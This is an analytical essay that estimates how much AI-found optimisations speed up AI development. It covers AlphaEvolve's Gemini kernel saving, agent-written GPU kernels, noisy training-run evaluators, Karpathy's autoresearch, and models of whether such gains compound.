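A training run that takes 1% less time is 1/0.99 = 1.0101 times as fast. If better algorithms divide the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by 3 each year, they produce the same gain in ln 1.0101 / ln 3 = 0.01005 / 1.0986 = 0.0091 years, or 3.3 days. The data-centre scheduler recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, so the natural comparison is with the growth of training compute. If training compute grows fivefold each year, it grows by 0.7% in ln 1.007 / ln 5 = 0.00698 / 1.609 = 0.0043 years, or 1.6 days.

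Both growth rates are round assumptions, and such estimates change as new models appear. The table gives results for a wider range of rates.

| Growth per year | Value of 1% less training time | Value of 0.7% more capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.3 days | 3.7 days |
| 3 times | 3.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 5 times | 2.3 days | 1.6 days |
| 10 times | 1.6 days | 1.1 days |

In every case, the gain equals less than a week of ordinary progress. The faster that progress is, the less time the gain saves, because the same improvement would have come sooner without it.

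The conversion gives a sense of scale and is not a forecast. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by counting the arithmetic operations that training needs. The tiling heuristic speeds up those operations without reducing their number, so this measure would not count it. The gain also puts Google ahead by about three days only once. At a growth rate of 3 times a year, matching ordinary progress with gains of this size alone would take about 109 of them a year, or roughly one every three days.

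The 0.7% gain helps AI development even less than the table suggests, because the scheduler's formula doesn't account for AI chips. Large training runs also tend to occupy whole machines for weeks, leaving few small gaps for a better packing rule to fill. The gain would be worth 1.6 days only if all of the recovered capacity were training compute, and very little of it can be.

Gains that are small in this sense can still be worth a lot of money. If a training run costs $100 million, a 1% reduction saves $1 million on every run of that size, which is probably far more than the search cost.

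### What Google has added since

The one-year report describes several more improvements to Google's infrastructure:

- AlphaEvolve found better cache replacement policies, the rules for what to discard when a fast memory is full. The search took two days, compared with months of intensive work by people.
- Spanner, one of Google's databases, now has 20% less *write amplification*, the ratio of the data written to storage to the data in the original request. If saving 1 GB used to cause 10 GB of writing, it would now cause 8 GB.
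- Insights from AlphaEvolve led to new ways of compiling software, which reduced the space that the software takes up by nearly 9%.

The percentages again describe parts of a system. Spanner spends only some of its time on writing, so 20% less write amplification doesn't make the database 20% faster. The report gives the time it took to find the cache policies but no figure for how much better they are. All three changes help run a large computing company, but the report doesn't connect any of them to training Gemini.

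It also contains no new figure for Gemini's training time. That is weak evidence that there were no further savings, since Google might have found some and kept them private. But more than a year later, any estimate still has to start from the 1% figure from May 2025.

### Kernels at NVIDIA and Meta

Other companies have since used AI systems to write kernels, and NVIDIA's results are a useful test because the existing kernels were already very good. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed steps of a system like AlphaEvolve with a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent reads the chip's documentation, edits the kernel, runs it, studies the result and decides what to try next. It spent seven days on attention for NVIDIA's B200 chip, explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions.

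The researchers compared the final kernel with cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library, and FlashAttention-4, a leading open-source kernel. For attention in which each word can draw only on earlier ones, it was 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, but only 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN. When words could also draw on later ones, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long texts, and the difference on short texts was within measurement error. Even the largest gain over cuDNN, 3.5%, would cut the running time of a job that spent 30% of its time on attention by only 1%.

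The same agent made a newer operation, Gated DeltaNet, up to 4.1 times as fast as the version in an open-source library. Its gain on ordinary attention was much smaller because experts had already spent months optimizing that operation for this chip, which left less to find. The size of a speed-up therefore depends at least as much on the quality of the old kernel as on the search. AlphaEvolve's 23% speed-up was over an expert's heuristic, but the public can't tell how close that heuristic was to the best possible.

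Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speed-ups of 1.25 to 17 times on production workloads. By the same reasoning, the 17-fold speed-up probably reflects a weak starting point. It may be more impressive that the system produced correct kernels for 480 combinations of operation and chip. Meta runs many kinds of model on several kinds of chip, and an operation can need a separate kernel for each chip.

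### Why speed-ups shrink

Three studies have measured both a part and the whole system in work other than Google's own training runs. *CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to improve a small matrix-multiplication kernel and measured, in one experiment, how much text OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B could produce with it. *FastKernels* (2026) tested kernels written by five AI agents, first alone and then inside the complete models that use them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) concerns a method for computing with encrypted data without decrypting it.

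| Case | Gain on the part | Gain on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini kernel | 23% faster | 1% less training time |
| CAKE, one GPU | 18–23% less kernel time | Up to 7.6% more text per second |
| CAKE, four GPUs | 18–23% less kernel time | Too small to measure |
| FastKernels | 1.6–6.6 times as fast | At most 1.25 times as fast |
| Encryption on TPUs | 2.7 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast |

The encryption speedup carries over almost completely to the whole because the slow step took 9.4 of the 10 milliseconds. AlphaEvolve cut that step to 3.5 milliseconds. By Amdahl's law, the total should then be about 4.1 milliseconds, and the researchers measured 4.

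In CAKE, similar kernel gains gave different results on one GPU and on four. By Amdahl's law, generating 7.6% more text per second on one GPU implies that the kernel took very roughly a third of the time. With four GPUs, each chip does less of the arithmetic and the chips have to exchange results, so the kernel's share was probably smaller, although Ye and colleagues do not explain the difference. Quoting only the one-GPU result would be accurate but would mislead anyone who uses four.

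Amdahl's law may not be the only reason for the FastKernels result. If a model spent all its time in kernels that had become at least 1.6 times as fast, the whole model would be at least 1.6 times as fast too. The best result was 1.25, so either the model spent much of its time outside those kernels or the kernels sped up less inside the real model than they had in isolation. *FastKernels* criticises earlier tests for using artificial inputs and weak baselines. It also found that only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly in the full models without changes, and the rest would need repairs before they could save any time.

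Test shapes matter for a similar reason. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) took its test problems from records of about 20 deployed models and found that the five most common operations accounted for about 64% of the chips' time. A test that weights every operation and shape equally would count a gain on a rare one as much as a gain on a common one. Google was therefore right to collect shapes from real users, although it would help to know how the company weighted them.

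The delay can also lie outside the kernel. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary search for a faster attention kernel that stalled at 0.78 times the speed of FlashAttention-4. The search had kept improving the new kernel, which already needed fewer clock cycles than FlashAttention-4. When the researchers asked where the time was going, the agent timed the complete call and found that the remaining gap came from copying data on the CPU.

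Timing only the kernel can also understate a gain. In another CAKE experiment, the agent merged several steps of a model into one kernel. GPU time fell by a factor of only about 1.2, but the complete operation became 4 to 6 times as fast, mainly because the old version launched five separate pieces of work with gaps between them.

The choice of baseline can even change whether a new part is measured as faster or slower. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Agent Teams*, report an attention kernel that is 1.2 times as fast as the one in FlashInfer, a widely used open library. FlashInfer makes a plan for each type of workload and reuses it while the workload stays the same. If the comparison leaves out planning time, the new kernel is slightly slower, at 0.96 times FlashInfer's speed. The 1.2 figure is fair for a service that plans as often as the test did, but too high for one that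 rarely plans. The new kernel was faster on 36 of the 47 production workloads and slower on the other 11.

Gorantala and colleagues avoided most of these problems by scoring the complete operation. They write that in their field, speeding up one part often fails to speed up the whole because moving data between processors becomes the bottleneck. They therefore let AlphaEvolve change several kernels at once but rewarded it only when the whole operation became faster. Its largest single gain came from deleting an unnecessary conversion between number formats, which cut the time from 6.3 to about 3.5 milliseconds.

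Google could not easily have scored each candidate tiling heuristic on a complete Gemini training run, because a run takes far too long. It could have timed a short stretch of training instead, which would take more compute than timing the kernel alone but would measure the speed of training as a whole.

### Who has checked these results

The 23%, 1%, 0.7% and 32% figures all come from Google's measurements of its own private systems. An outsider can verify AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication method with a few lines of code, but cannot rerun Gemini's training with the old heuristic. Meta's figures have the same limitation.

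NVIDIA's comparison is partly open. Chen and colleagues used the public version of FlashAttention-4 and its developers' own timing script, and averaged ten runs. But they tested the final kernel only on the configurations that had guided the search. Their best evidence against overfitting is that the agent adapted the kernel to a related form of attention in about 30 minutes, and the result beat cuDNN by up to 7.0%.

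Some of the newer work is easier to check. Ye and colleagues submitted four of their kernel changes to public projects, and Oliaro and colleagues released their kernels, test programs and complete records of the agents' work. Oliaro and colleagues also report that, on the B200 and similar chips, their kernel is 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 but only 1.07 times as fast as the best available kernel for each test, which is often cuDNN.

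The benchmarks come closest to an independent test, because the agents' developers did not choose the tasks, and their results are less favourable. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, none of six leading coding agents matched the kernel already in production. The best reached only 10.7% of an estimated hardware limit.

The benchmark results seem to contradict NVIDIA's, but the conditions were different. The benchmark hid where its problems came from so that an agent could not just recall a known kernel. Chen and colleagues gave their agent existing kernels to study, including the source code of FlashAttention-4, and a week to improve on them. Google's case is closer to NVIDIA's, since AlphaEvolve improved one part of a working kernel. The benchmark results therefore give reason to doubt that an agent can replace kernel engineers in general, but only weak reason to doubt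 Google's 23% speedup.

The 1% seems credible to me only in the sense that a reader should take it as the right order of magnitude.

The figure is modest and fits the pattern in which large kernel gains become small overall gains. Google published it alongside the more flattering 23%.

### Engineering time

AlphaEvolve also saved engineers' time. According to Novikov and colleagues, optimising the Gemini kernel took days of automated experiments instead of several months of dedicated engineering. Meta claims that the time for its kernels fell from weeks to hours. The 1% doesn't include these savings, so they need to be counted separately.

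In such a comparison, Google knows how long the search ran but can only estimate how long its engineers would have needed. The "days" also seem to cover only the experiments, not the work people did before and after them.

Amdahl's law applies to this work too. Suppose an improvement takes one month to set up, four months to tune and one month to check and deploy. If a search cuts the tuning to a week, that stage is about 16 times as fast, but the whole project still takes about 2¼ months instead of 6, so it is only 2.7 times as fast. Speeding up the search further would save at most another week.

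The search may also need more human guidance than the word "automated" suggests. Oliaro and colleagues first built an agent that worked on its own, with profiling tools, documentation and a store of lessons. After 133 steps and about 62 hours, its attention kernel ran at half the speed of FlashAttention-3, the standard kernel for that chip. They then used a simpler agent and sent it 40 short messages, 17 of which were questions, such as what was slowing down the average. Its kernel reached 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 after about 41 hours of active work.

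The person wrote no kernel code, but had the expertise to know which measurement to ask for. The comparison is weakened because the researchers ran each agent only once and the second had already worked on a similar task for two days. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, report that their agent ran for seven days without human intervention. How much guidance a search needs probably depends on the target and on how good the starting kernel is.

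Even so, the saved time could matter more than the saved compute. Suppose a company has 50 kernel engineers and uses searches to save four months of work on each of ten kernels a year. That frees 40 months of work, or about 7% of the team's time, compared with 1% of a training budget. The effect on AI development as a whole would be smaller, because kernel engineers are only a small part of the staff who produce a new model.

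The two gains also last for different lengths of time. The tiling heuristic is specific to one kernel, one kind of chip and the shapes its users needed, so its 1% gain may disappear when Google changes any of them. The ability to find a new heuristic in days is useful for every new chip, and Novikov and colleagues list faster kernel design for new hardware among their reasons for the project.

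## Using a training run as the evaluator

A faster kernel shortens training but leaves the model essentially the same. Differences in quality between language models come mostly from their architecture, training data, loss function (the error that training tries to reduce) and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. A search can work on any of these if the evaluator trains a model with each candidate and scores the result.

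In a Google Cloud tutorial, *Evolving LLM fine-tuning hyperparameters with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, AlphaEvolve rewrites a Python function that returns a list of settings. For each version, a GPU uses those settings to fine-tune a small Gemma model (train it further on a narrower task) and then measures its error on held-out data. The tutorial calls training with both configurations "the only honest way" to compare them.

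### Cost, noise and stand-ins

Training runs are slow evaluators. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), a study of AI agents that run machine-learning experiments, explains why the experiments come to use most of the compute. One set of chips can generate many agents' proposals at once, but each experiment occupies its own machine until it finishes. The researchers trained their agents three to four times faster by replacing the experiments with a model that predicts their results, though the predictions contain errors and bias.

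Training runs are also noisy. A kernel that takes 80 milliseconds will take about 80 milliseconds again, but the same training recipe produces a different model with each new *seed*, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the training data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model with only the seed changed and found that the variance between runs was about twice the sampling error researchers usually report.

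Noise can reverse a conclusion. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested two ways of training a model on its own answers, with three seeds each and the same 175 problems. With the first seed, a method based on majority voting taught the model to solve 20 problems it had failed before and made it fail 11 it had solved before, a net gain of 9. With the other two seeds, the method produced net losses of 10 and 6. The other method, STaR, produced a net gain with every seed.

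Even without noise, training a full-size model for every candidate would take too much compute, so researchers train a small model for a short time and hope that the best changes also work for the large one.

If a change affects only speed, the evaluator can time a short stretch of training, which avoids most of these difficulties. Testing a change that affects quality requires a real training run.

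### What a fixed budget can test

Suppose a company sets aside 1,000,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips for about six weeks. It is looking for changes that improve the score by 1%, and scores from repeated runs of one recipe have a standard deviation of 1%.

If the company runs the original and a candidate once each, the difference between their results has a standard deviation of about 1.4%. A change with no effect will appear at least 1% better in 24% of comparisons. A change that is truly 1% better will look worse than the original equally often.

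*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, gives a standard formula for the number of repeats needed:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the gain to detect, and V is the variance of the difference between one run of each version. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. With independent runs, V = 1² + 1² = 2 and δ = 1, so n is 15.7, which rounds up to 16 runs of each version. The right-hand column of the table reserves 16 runs for the original.

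| Cost of one run | Candidates tested once | Candidates tested 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 chip-hour | 1,000,000 | 62,499 |
| 100 chip-hours | 10,000 | 624 |
| 10,000 chip-hours | 100 | 5 |

Sixteen runs are not enough to trust every winner. Half of the 5% false alarms are apparent gains, so a useless candidate has a 2.5% chance of passing, and about 16 would pass if all 624 candidates in the middle row were useless. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so a 2% gain needs 4 runs of each version and a 0.5% gain needs 63.

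Testing in stages saves compute here too. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first runs the original with several seeds to measure the noise. It then runs each candidate once and retests the best one with new seeds before crediting it, adding more seeds if the first retest is inconclusive.

False winners seem to distort the list of discoveries more than the final result, at least when most of them are harmless. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) compared eight rules for accepting changes to an AI agent when every change faces the same benchmark. In three of its runs, the rule "keep whatever scores best" accepted 35 changes, 6 of which were not real improvements. The study's own, more careful rule accepted 10, all real. But over 30 runs, average improvement was almost the same under the two rules, at 7.04 and 7.02 percentage points. An extremely cautious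 rule gained only 2.35 points because it rejected too many good changes.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, released a small system called autoresearch. An AI agent edits the file that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and measures its error on new text. If the error has fallen, the edited file becomes the starting point for the next experiment. Autoresearch is simpler than AlphaEvolve because it keeps only one version of the file instead of a store of programs.

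Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. According to Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, combining them cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent had searched with a 12-layer model, and the improvements carried over to a 24-layer one.

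The search measured quality after a fixed time, but the headline result is the time needed to reach a fixed quality. A recipe that produces a better model in five minutes usually also needs less time to reach a given quality.

Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, so the 11% is more impressive than it would be from a careless starting point. But the changes Schmid lists are mostly repairs and better constants, and a patient expert could have found any of them. The agent added a missing scaling factor to the attention step, applied regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme values) to one part of the model, and adjusted the training method's settings.

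The number of improvements is weak evidence by itself. If none of the 700 changes had any effect and the scores varied only by chance, about 6 would still be expected to beat the best score so far (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701). The agent found about three times as many, which suggests that most were real. The result on the larger model is better evidence because it was a held-out test. Twenty changes kept only because of lucky scores would have been unlikely to make a different model train 11% faster.

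Garry's List describes a run on eight GPUs that had kept 29 changes after 276 experiments. This may have been an early stage of the two-day run, in which case some of the kept changes did not make the final list of 20.

Karpathy published the code, so anyone can rerun the system. Schmid is enthusiastic about the approach but points out that this was not a controlled study.

### Tuned and untuned recipes

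Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search more systematically in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*. Several agents, each specialising in an area such as architecture or data, edited training code and could read a shared record of earlier results. People made no decisions during the search, and the agents could not change the evaluator.

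| Task | What counts | Start | Best | Change | Trials | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Prediction error within 10 minutes of training (lower is better) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | −0.81% | 900 | 36 |
| nanochat, 12 layers | Score on language tasks within a fixed time (higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | +38.7% | 200 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench | Time to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy | 26.36 s | 25.15 s | −4.59% | 97 | 4 |

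Parameter Golf is an OpenAI competition to build the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes. Competitors had already cut the error by 11.7% from OpenAI's simple reference version, and the agents started from a public recipe that included those gains. After 900 trials and up to 1,200 GPU-hours of training, the agents improved the recipe by another 0.81%.

The gain on nanochat, Karpathy's code for training small models, was far larger, mainly because the starting recipe ran slowly on the researchers' hardware. An agent noticed that the attention step used a slow method and moved all 12 layers to a faster one. Later trials used the time saved to train for longer, which improved the quality score.

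By the calculation above, chance could produce about five records in 200 trials, so the five kept nanochat changes would prove little if they were small. But the largest raised the score by 0.033, about a fifth of its starting value, which is very unlikely to be luck. Some of the Parameter Golf gains are harder to trust. One kept change lowered the error from 1.072251 to 1.072246, or about 0.0005%. A single run could show that such a gain is real only if repeated runs gave almost identical results.

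On the image task, the measured gain depended heavily on the baseline. The task's developers had reported a time of 27.3 seconds, but when Ning and colleagues ran the same code under their own conditions with ten seeds, it took 26.36 seconds, 3.5% less. Their 4.59% gain would have been 7.9% if they had compared with the published time. Part of the gain also came from skipping progress checks during training, which saves time in a speed contest but doesn't help researchers learn how to train a better model.

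Ning and colleagues say that the agents combined and repaired known techniques and did not invent anything comparable to the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. They released their code and trial records, so outsiders can check the work.

### ShinkaEvolve's loss term

ShinkaEvolve's developers used it to search for a better loss function for *mixture-of-experts* models. These models divide part of the network into many small "experts", and a router saves computation by sending each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. Routers tend to send too many tokens to some experts and too few to others, so model developers add to the loss a load-balancing term that penalises uneven use.

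For each expert, the established term multiplies how often the router selects it by the average probability the router gives it, then adds up the results. An expert the router almost never selects contributes almost nothing to the sum, so the term does little to bring it back into use.

ShinkaEvolve started from this term and added another for neglected experts. If f is how often the router selects an expert, the new term adds

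0.1 × s × (τ − f)

for every expert with f below the threshold τ, and nothing for the others. It then averages the result over the layers. With 64 experts, τ is 0.064/64 = 0.001, so the term affects only experts that the router selects less than 0.1% of the time. The factor s rises from 0.5, when the router spreads its choices evenly, to 1.5, when it concentrates on one expert.

To score a candidate, the evaluator trained a model with 556 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on 2 billion tokens. The score was the model's prediction error, which was the main target, plus a measure of how unevenly it used its experts. Lower scores were better. Because each test was a training run, the search had only 30 rounds.

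The developers then trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on almost 30 billion tokens, using three weights for the load-balancing loss. Models trained with the new version of the loss consistently did slightly better than those trained with the established one, both at predicting text and on seven benchmarks. If compute grows with parameters times tokens, each large run used about 70 times as much as a small one. Six large runs, one for each loss at each weight, would have used about 14 times as much compute as the whole search.

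The starting point was strong, since developers of popular open models had used the same established term. The new term would add less than 0.01 even if the router neglected nearly every expert in a layer, while the established term is at least 1 when the experts share the work evenly. A small term can still have an effect, because training responds to how a loss changes and not to its size. The advantage also grew with the weight of the loss, as expected if the effect is real. But testing three weights doesn't measure how much results vary between random seeds, and the search system's developers ran the tests themselves. Repeating one setting with several seeds would show whether the small advantage exceeds the noise.

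### Klarna's training pipeline

Klarna used AlphaEvolve on one of its largest training pipelines. In Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius's 2026 announcement, Klarna's engineers say they doubled the pipeline's throughput and improved the model's quality. Klarna trains such models on billions of payment events, according to Google Cloud's profile of Rex Lin, who led the project.

Klarna's main target was speed, but the new pipeline also had to meet a quality requirement, which it exceeded. Klarna tested nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, an average of one every five minutes, so it must have used short tests, many machines at once, or both. It is very unlikely that each candidate trained a complete model.

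The search also had to keep training reproducible, as rules for financial services require. InfoQ (2026) calls this "bit-exact reproducibility", which presumably means that repeating a run with the same code and seed gives an identical model. It cannot mean that the new pipeline produces the same model as the old one, because the quality improved. Reproducibility makes a result easy to audit, but it does not show how much of the improvement in quality was luck, because the score can still change with the seed.

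The public record does not show how well Klarna had tuned the pipeline beforehand. The engineers say the search found "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". An anonymous blog post retelling Klarna's account describes more ordinary changes, although it is a weak source. It says the first gains came from using lower-precision numbers where possible and moving data to the GPU in the background. Later gains came from keeping running totals on the GPU instead of repeatedly sending them to the CPU. Engineers have used these techniques for years, so a doubling would be less surprising if the post is accurate.

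No outsider appears to have checked the result. Customers run their evaluators on their own computers, so Google does not need to see the data, and the trade press has only repeated the company's figures. The same is true of the result at Schrödinger, a chemistry software company. Google DeepMind's one-year report credits AlphaEvolve with making Schrödinger's models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast to train and run.

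### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an exercise that the company gives to each model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. The score is based on speed at equal correctness, so it doesn't depend on whether the trained model gets better.

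Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic warns in a footnote that these numbers are not real training speed-ups, because they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A careful engineer's code would not leave room for a 52-fold speed-up. If the original code took 100 minutes, the earlier model's 3-fold speed-up would cut that to 33 minutes and the later model's 52-fold speed-up to just under 2, so the earlier model had already removed two-thirds of the running time.

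The comparison between models is more useful, because the task stayed the same and only the model changed. It supports the claim that newer models are much better at this kind of optimisation. The comparison with people is weaker, since Anthropic does not give the time Claude took or say how far a person would get in a week. Anthropic designed, ran and reported the test itself.

### From small models to large ones

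A change that helps a small model can fail on a large one for several reasons. The small-scale gain may have been luck, as with the false winners above. The best settings also change with model size. In nanochat, 12-layer models trained well with batches of about 500,000 tokens, but 26-layer models did better with larger batches. Finally, a short test favors fast early learning, so a higher learning rate might improve the result of a five-minute run but ruin a run that lasts for weeks.

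Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, the company's account of training its own model, says that promising results from small-scale experiments sometimes don't carry over to larger ones. Anthropic reports a more recent example, in which its agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Using about $18,000 of compute, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and those of a model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But the agents' result "didn't transfer cleanly" to models of the size Anthropic uses in production.

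Autoresearch and ShinkaEvolve are counterevidence, since their changes still worked on a larger model. *Proxy OPD* (July 2026) measured transfer across two gaps in model size. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to improve models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, then used what they had learned to train one with 8 billion. The largest model improved on every benchmark. On following instructions, its score rose from 30.6 to 56.3 with help from the 4-billion model, but only to 45.1 with help from the 1.7-billion model. A simpler method of learning from the 1.7-billion model reached 47.7. On code, however, the 1.7-billion model gave the best average result.

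This experiment transferred what a model had learned instead of a recipe, so it is only indirect evidence about searches. Like the other cases, it suggests that an improvement found on a small model often still helps a somewhat larger one, though the size of the gain can change considerably. ShinkaEvolve's test model had only about five times as many parameters as the model used in its search, and the largest companies train much bigger models. None of these successes shows that a gain would carry over to models that large.

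Some of the change with size may be predictable. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) trained an agent to use cheap experiments to choose settings for expensive ones. The agent learned rules such as using a lower learning rate for larger models and a slightly higher one when training on more text. If such rules hold, a company could adjust a small-scale discovery to the new size instead of copying it unchanged.

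A company still has to confirm its findings at full size. In the worked example, testing four separate 1% gains at 10,000 chip-hours per run would take 16 runs of each change and 16 of the original, or 800,000 chip-hours. If the gains add up to 4%, the same formula shows that testing all four changes together would take only two runs with the changes and two without, or 40,000 chip-hours. Karpathy also tested his 20 changes together. But a combined test cannot show which changes helped, and a harmful one can go unnoticed among the good ones.

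A search can also avoid the transfer problem by training the target model itself. *Athanor* (October 2026) described a team of agents that trained a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to the level of the version its maker had tuned to follow instructions. The researchers fixed the evaluation in advance, removed test questions from the training data and confirmed the result on held-out benchmarks. They also published the system so others can repeat the work.

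The agents matched but did not surpass an existing model, and much of their public training data came from stronger models. The researchers found that the clearest limit was the lack of variety in the agents' ideas. Four copies of the same agent settled on one recipe early and tested few alternatives, so a larger budget alone would not have made them explore more.

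## Testing whether the gains compound

Gains compound, in the sense that matters for AI development, only when one saving makes later savings larger or more frequent than they would otherwise have been. If a company's AI finds a new, unrelated 1% saving in training time every year, training takes 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4% of its original time after ten years. These are still one-off gains, and the tenth is no larger or easier to find than the first.

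A growing list of successes could appear whether or not the gains compound, because a company that adds engineers and chips will find more savings anyway. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that speeds up while outside inputs such as human labour and training compute stay fixed. No AI company keeps these inputs fixed, so outsiders have to estimate what would happen if one did.

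### A simple model and what it leaves out

If the feedback factor f is below 1, a first gain of x eventually grows to x/(1 − f), but the formula does not show how long this takes. The table shows how far a first gain of 1% has grown over time, assuming that each round of feedback takes four months.

| f | After 1 year | After 3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11% | 1.11% | 1.11% |
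| 0.5 | 1.88% | 2.00% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 3.44% | 6.51% | 10% |
| 1 | 4% | 10% | No limit |
| 1.1 | 4.64% | 15.9% | No limit |

After a year, the processes with f at 0.9 and 1.1 look much alike, although the first will level off at 10% while the second keeps growing. If a round took three years instead of four months, the process with f at 1.1 would reach only 2.1% after three years.

Delay also limits how much money can help. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a ceiling of (ln R)/τ per year on how fast the extra progress can grow, where τ is the length of a round in years and R corresponds to f. With R at 1.5, the extra progress can grow at most 2.25-fold a year if rounds take six months, and at most 14% a year if they take three years, however many chips the company buys.

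The simple model also treats f as constant, but problems tend to get harder. Burtsev defines R as χa/σ, where a measures how much a small improvement in AI raises research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and release, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. In his illustrative scenarios, progress x runs from 0 to a limit of 1, and σ = 2/(1 − x). If χa stays at 3, R starts at 1.5, falls to 1 when a third of the possible progress is complete, and is 0.75 at the halfway point. The loop therefore amplifies itself for a while and then stops doing so. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit and restart the amplification.

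Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel already running at half the chip's maximum speed can at most double in speed. By contrast, the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Feedback that depends on faster kernels should therefore run out much sooner than feedback that depends on better training methods.

Measuring f for one organisation at a time can also underestimate it. Burtsev shows that several organisations can amplify one another's progress even when none of them could do so alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has a feedback factor of 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from the other's. Their combined factor is then 1.1. Published methods such as AlphaEvolve's design can help other laboratories in this way, but a tiling heuristic for Google's private kernel helps only Google.

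### Google's own description of the loop

The feedback loops that Novikov and colleagues describe as "on the order of months" are for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve, which is only one part of Google's AI development. They call the gains "moderate", which describes their size and does not estimate the feedback factor, f. A 1% gain could be moderate whether f is large or zero.

Novikov and colleagues expect more discoveries, mainly because they think these successes will persuade more people to build good evaluators. That would give Google a growing supply of gains, with people doing the extra work. This is a kind of feedback, but it depends on managers' decisions and budgets and doesn't require the AI to get any better.

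Revenue could strengthen this effect. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more compute and data. Google now sells AlphaEvolve to companies such as FM Logistic, which improved its routing efficiency by 10.4%, according to Google DeepMind's one-year report. The report does not give the revenue from these customers or update the white paper's description of the loop.

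### How strong each path could be

A loop through AlphaEvolve can return only the gains that AlphaEvolve finds. Suppose such searches find savings worth 1% of training time each year, and one saving makes the searches 1% more productive. The searches would then save an extra 0.01% a year (1% of 1%), which adds 0.01 to f for each year the benefit lasts.

The gains from AI research as a whole are much larger. If better algorithms triple the efficiency of training each year, making research 1% more productive adds about 1.1% to that efficiency in the first year (ln 3 is about 1.1), before allowing for problems getting harder. This is about a hundred times the corresponding gain from evolutionary search, so a feedback loop could be strong in AI research generally even if it is very weak in this kind of search.

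The table gives rough estimates for a first saving of 1% in training time. They assume that the searches find another 1% a year.

| Path | Contribution to f | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Freed compute pays for more searches | Close to 0 | Weeks |
| Freed compute pays for other research | 0.07 to 0.7 | Months to years |
| The next model is ready sooner | 0.003 for each training run | Months |
| A larger model writes better programs | At most about 0.01 a year | Months |
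| Engineers gain time | 0.007 for each search | Weeks to months |
| Better chips | Unknown | Years |
| Search results train the next model | Unknown | Months |

The first four paths spend the same saving in different ways, so their contributions cannot simply be added together.

Google already has a good reason to run more searches if another 1% saving would be worth more than the compute needed to find it. The number of searches is therefore more likely to be limited by suitable targets, good evaluators and people's time than by compute. Extra compute for an existing search would not help much either, because scores usually stop improving well before the budget runs out, a pattern Pelleriti and colleagues call "jackpot-then-flat".

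The freed compute could go to ordinary experiments instead. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The faster kernel would free about 0.1% of research compute if it speeds up only those runs, and 1% if it speeds up every experiment as well. They also cite an estimate that salaries make up a third of the cost of developing a model, so compute may account for roughly two-thirds. On their assumptions, 1% more of every research input eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, and 1% more compute alone would make them about 0.67% more efficient.

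This is the largest estimate in the table, but it doesn't depend on who found the saving, because an equally fast kernel written by an engineer would free the same compute. It also holds only if Google uses all of that compute for research and waits for the results.

Cutting 1% from a 100-day training run finishes the model one day earlier. If every later search then starts a day earlier, the company gets one extra day's worth of gains. At 1% a year, that is 1/365 of 1%.

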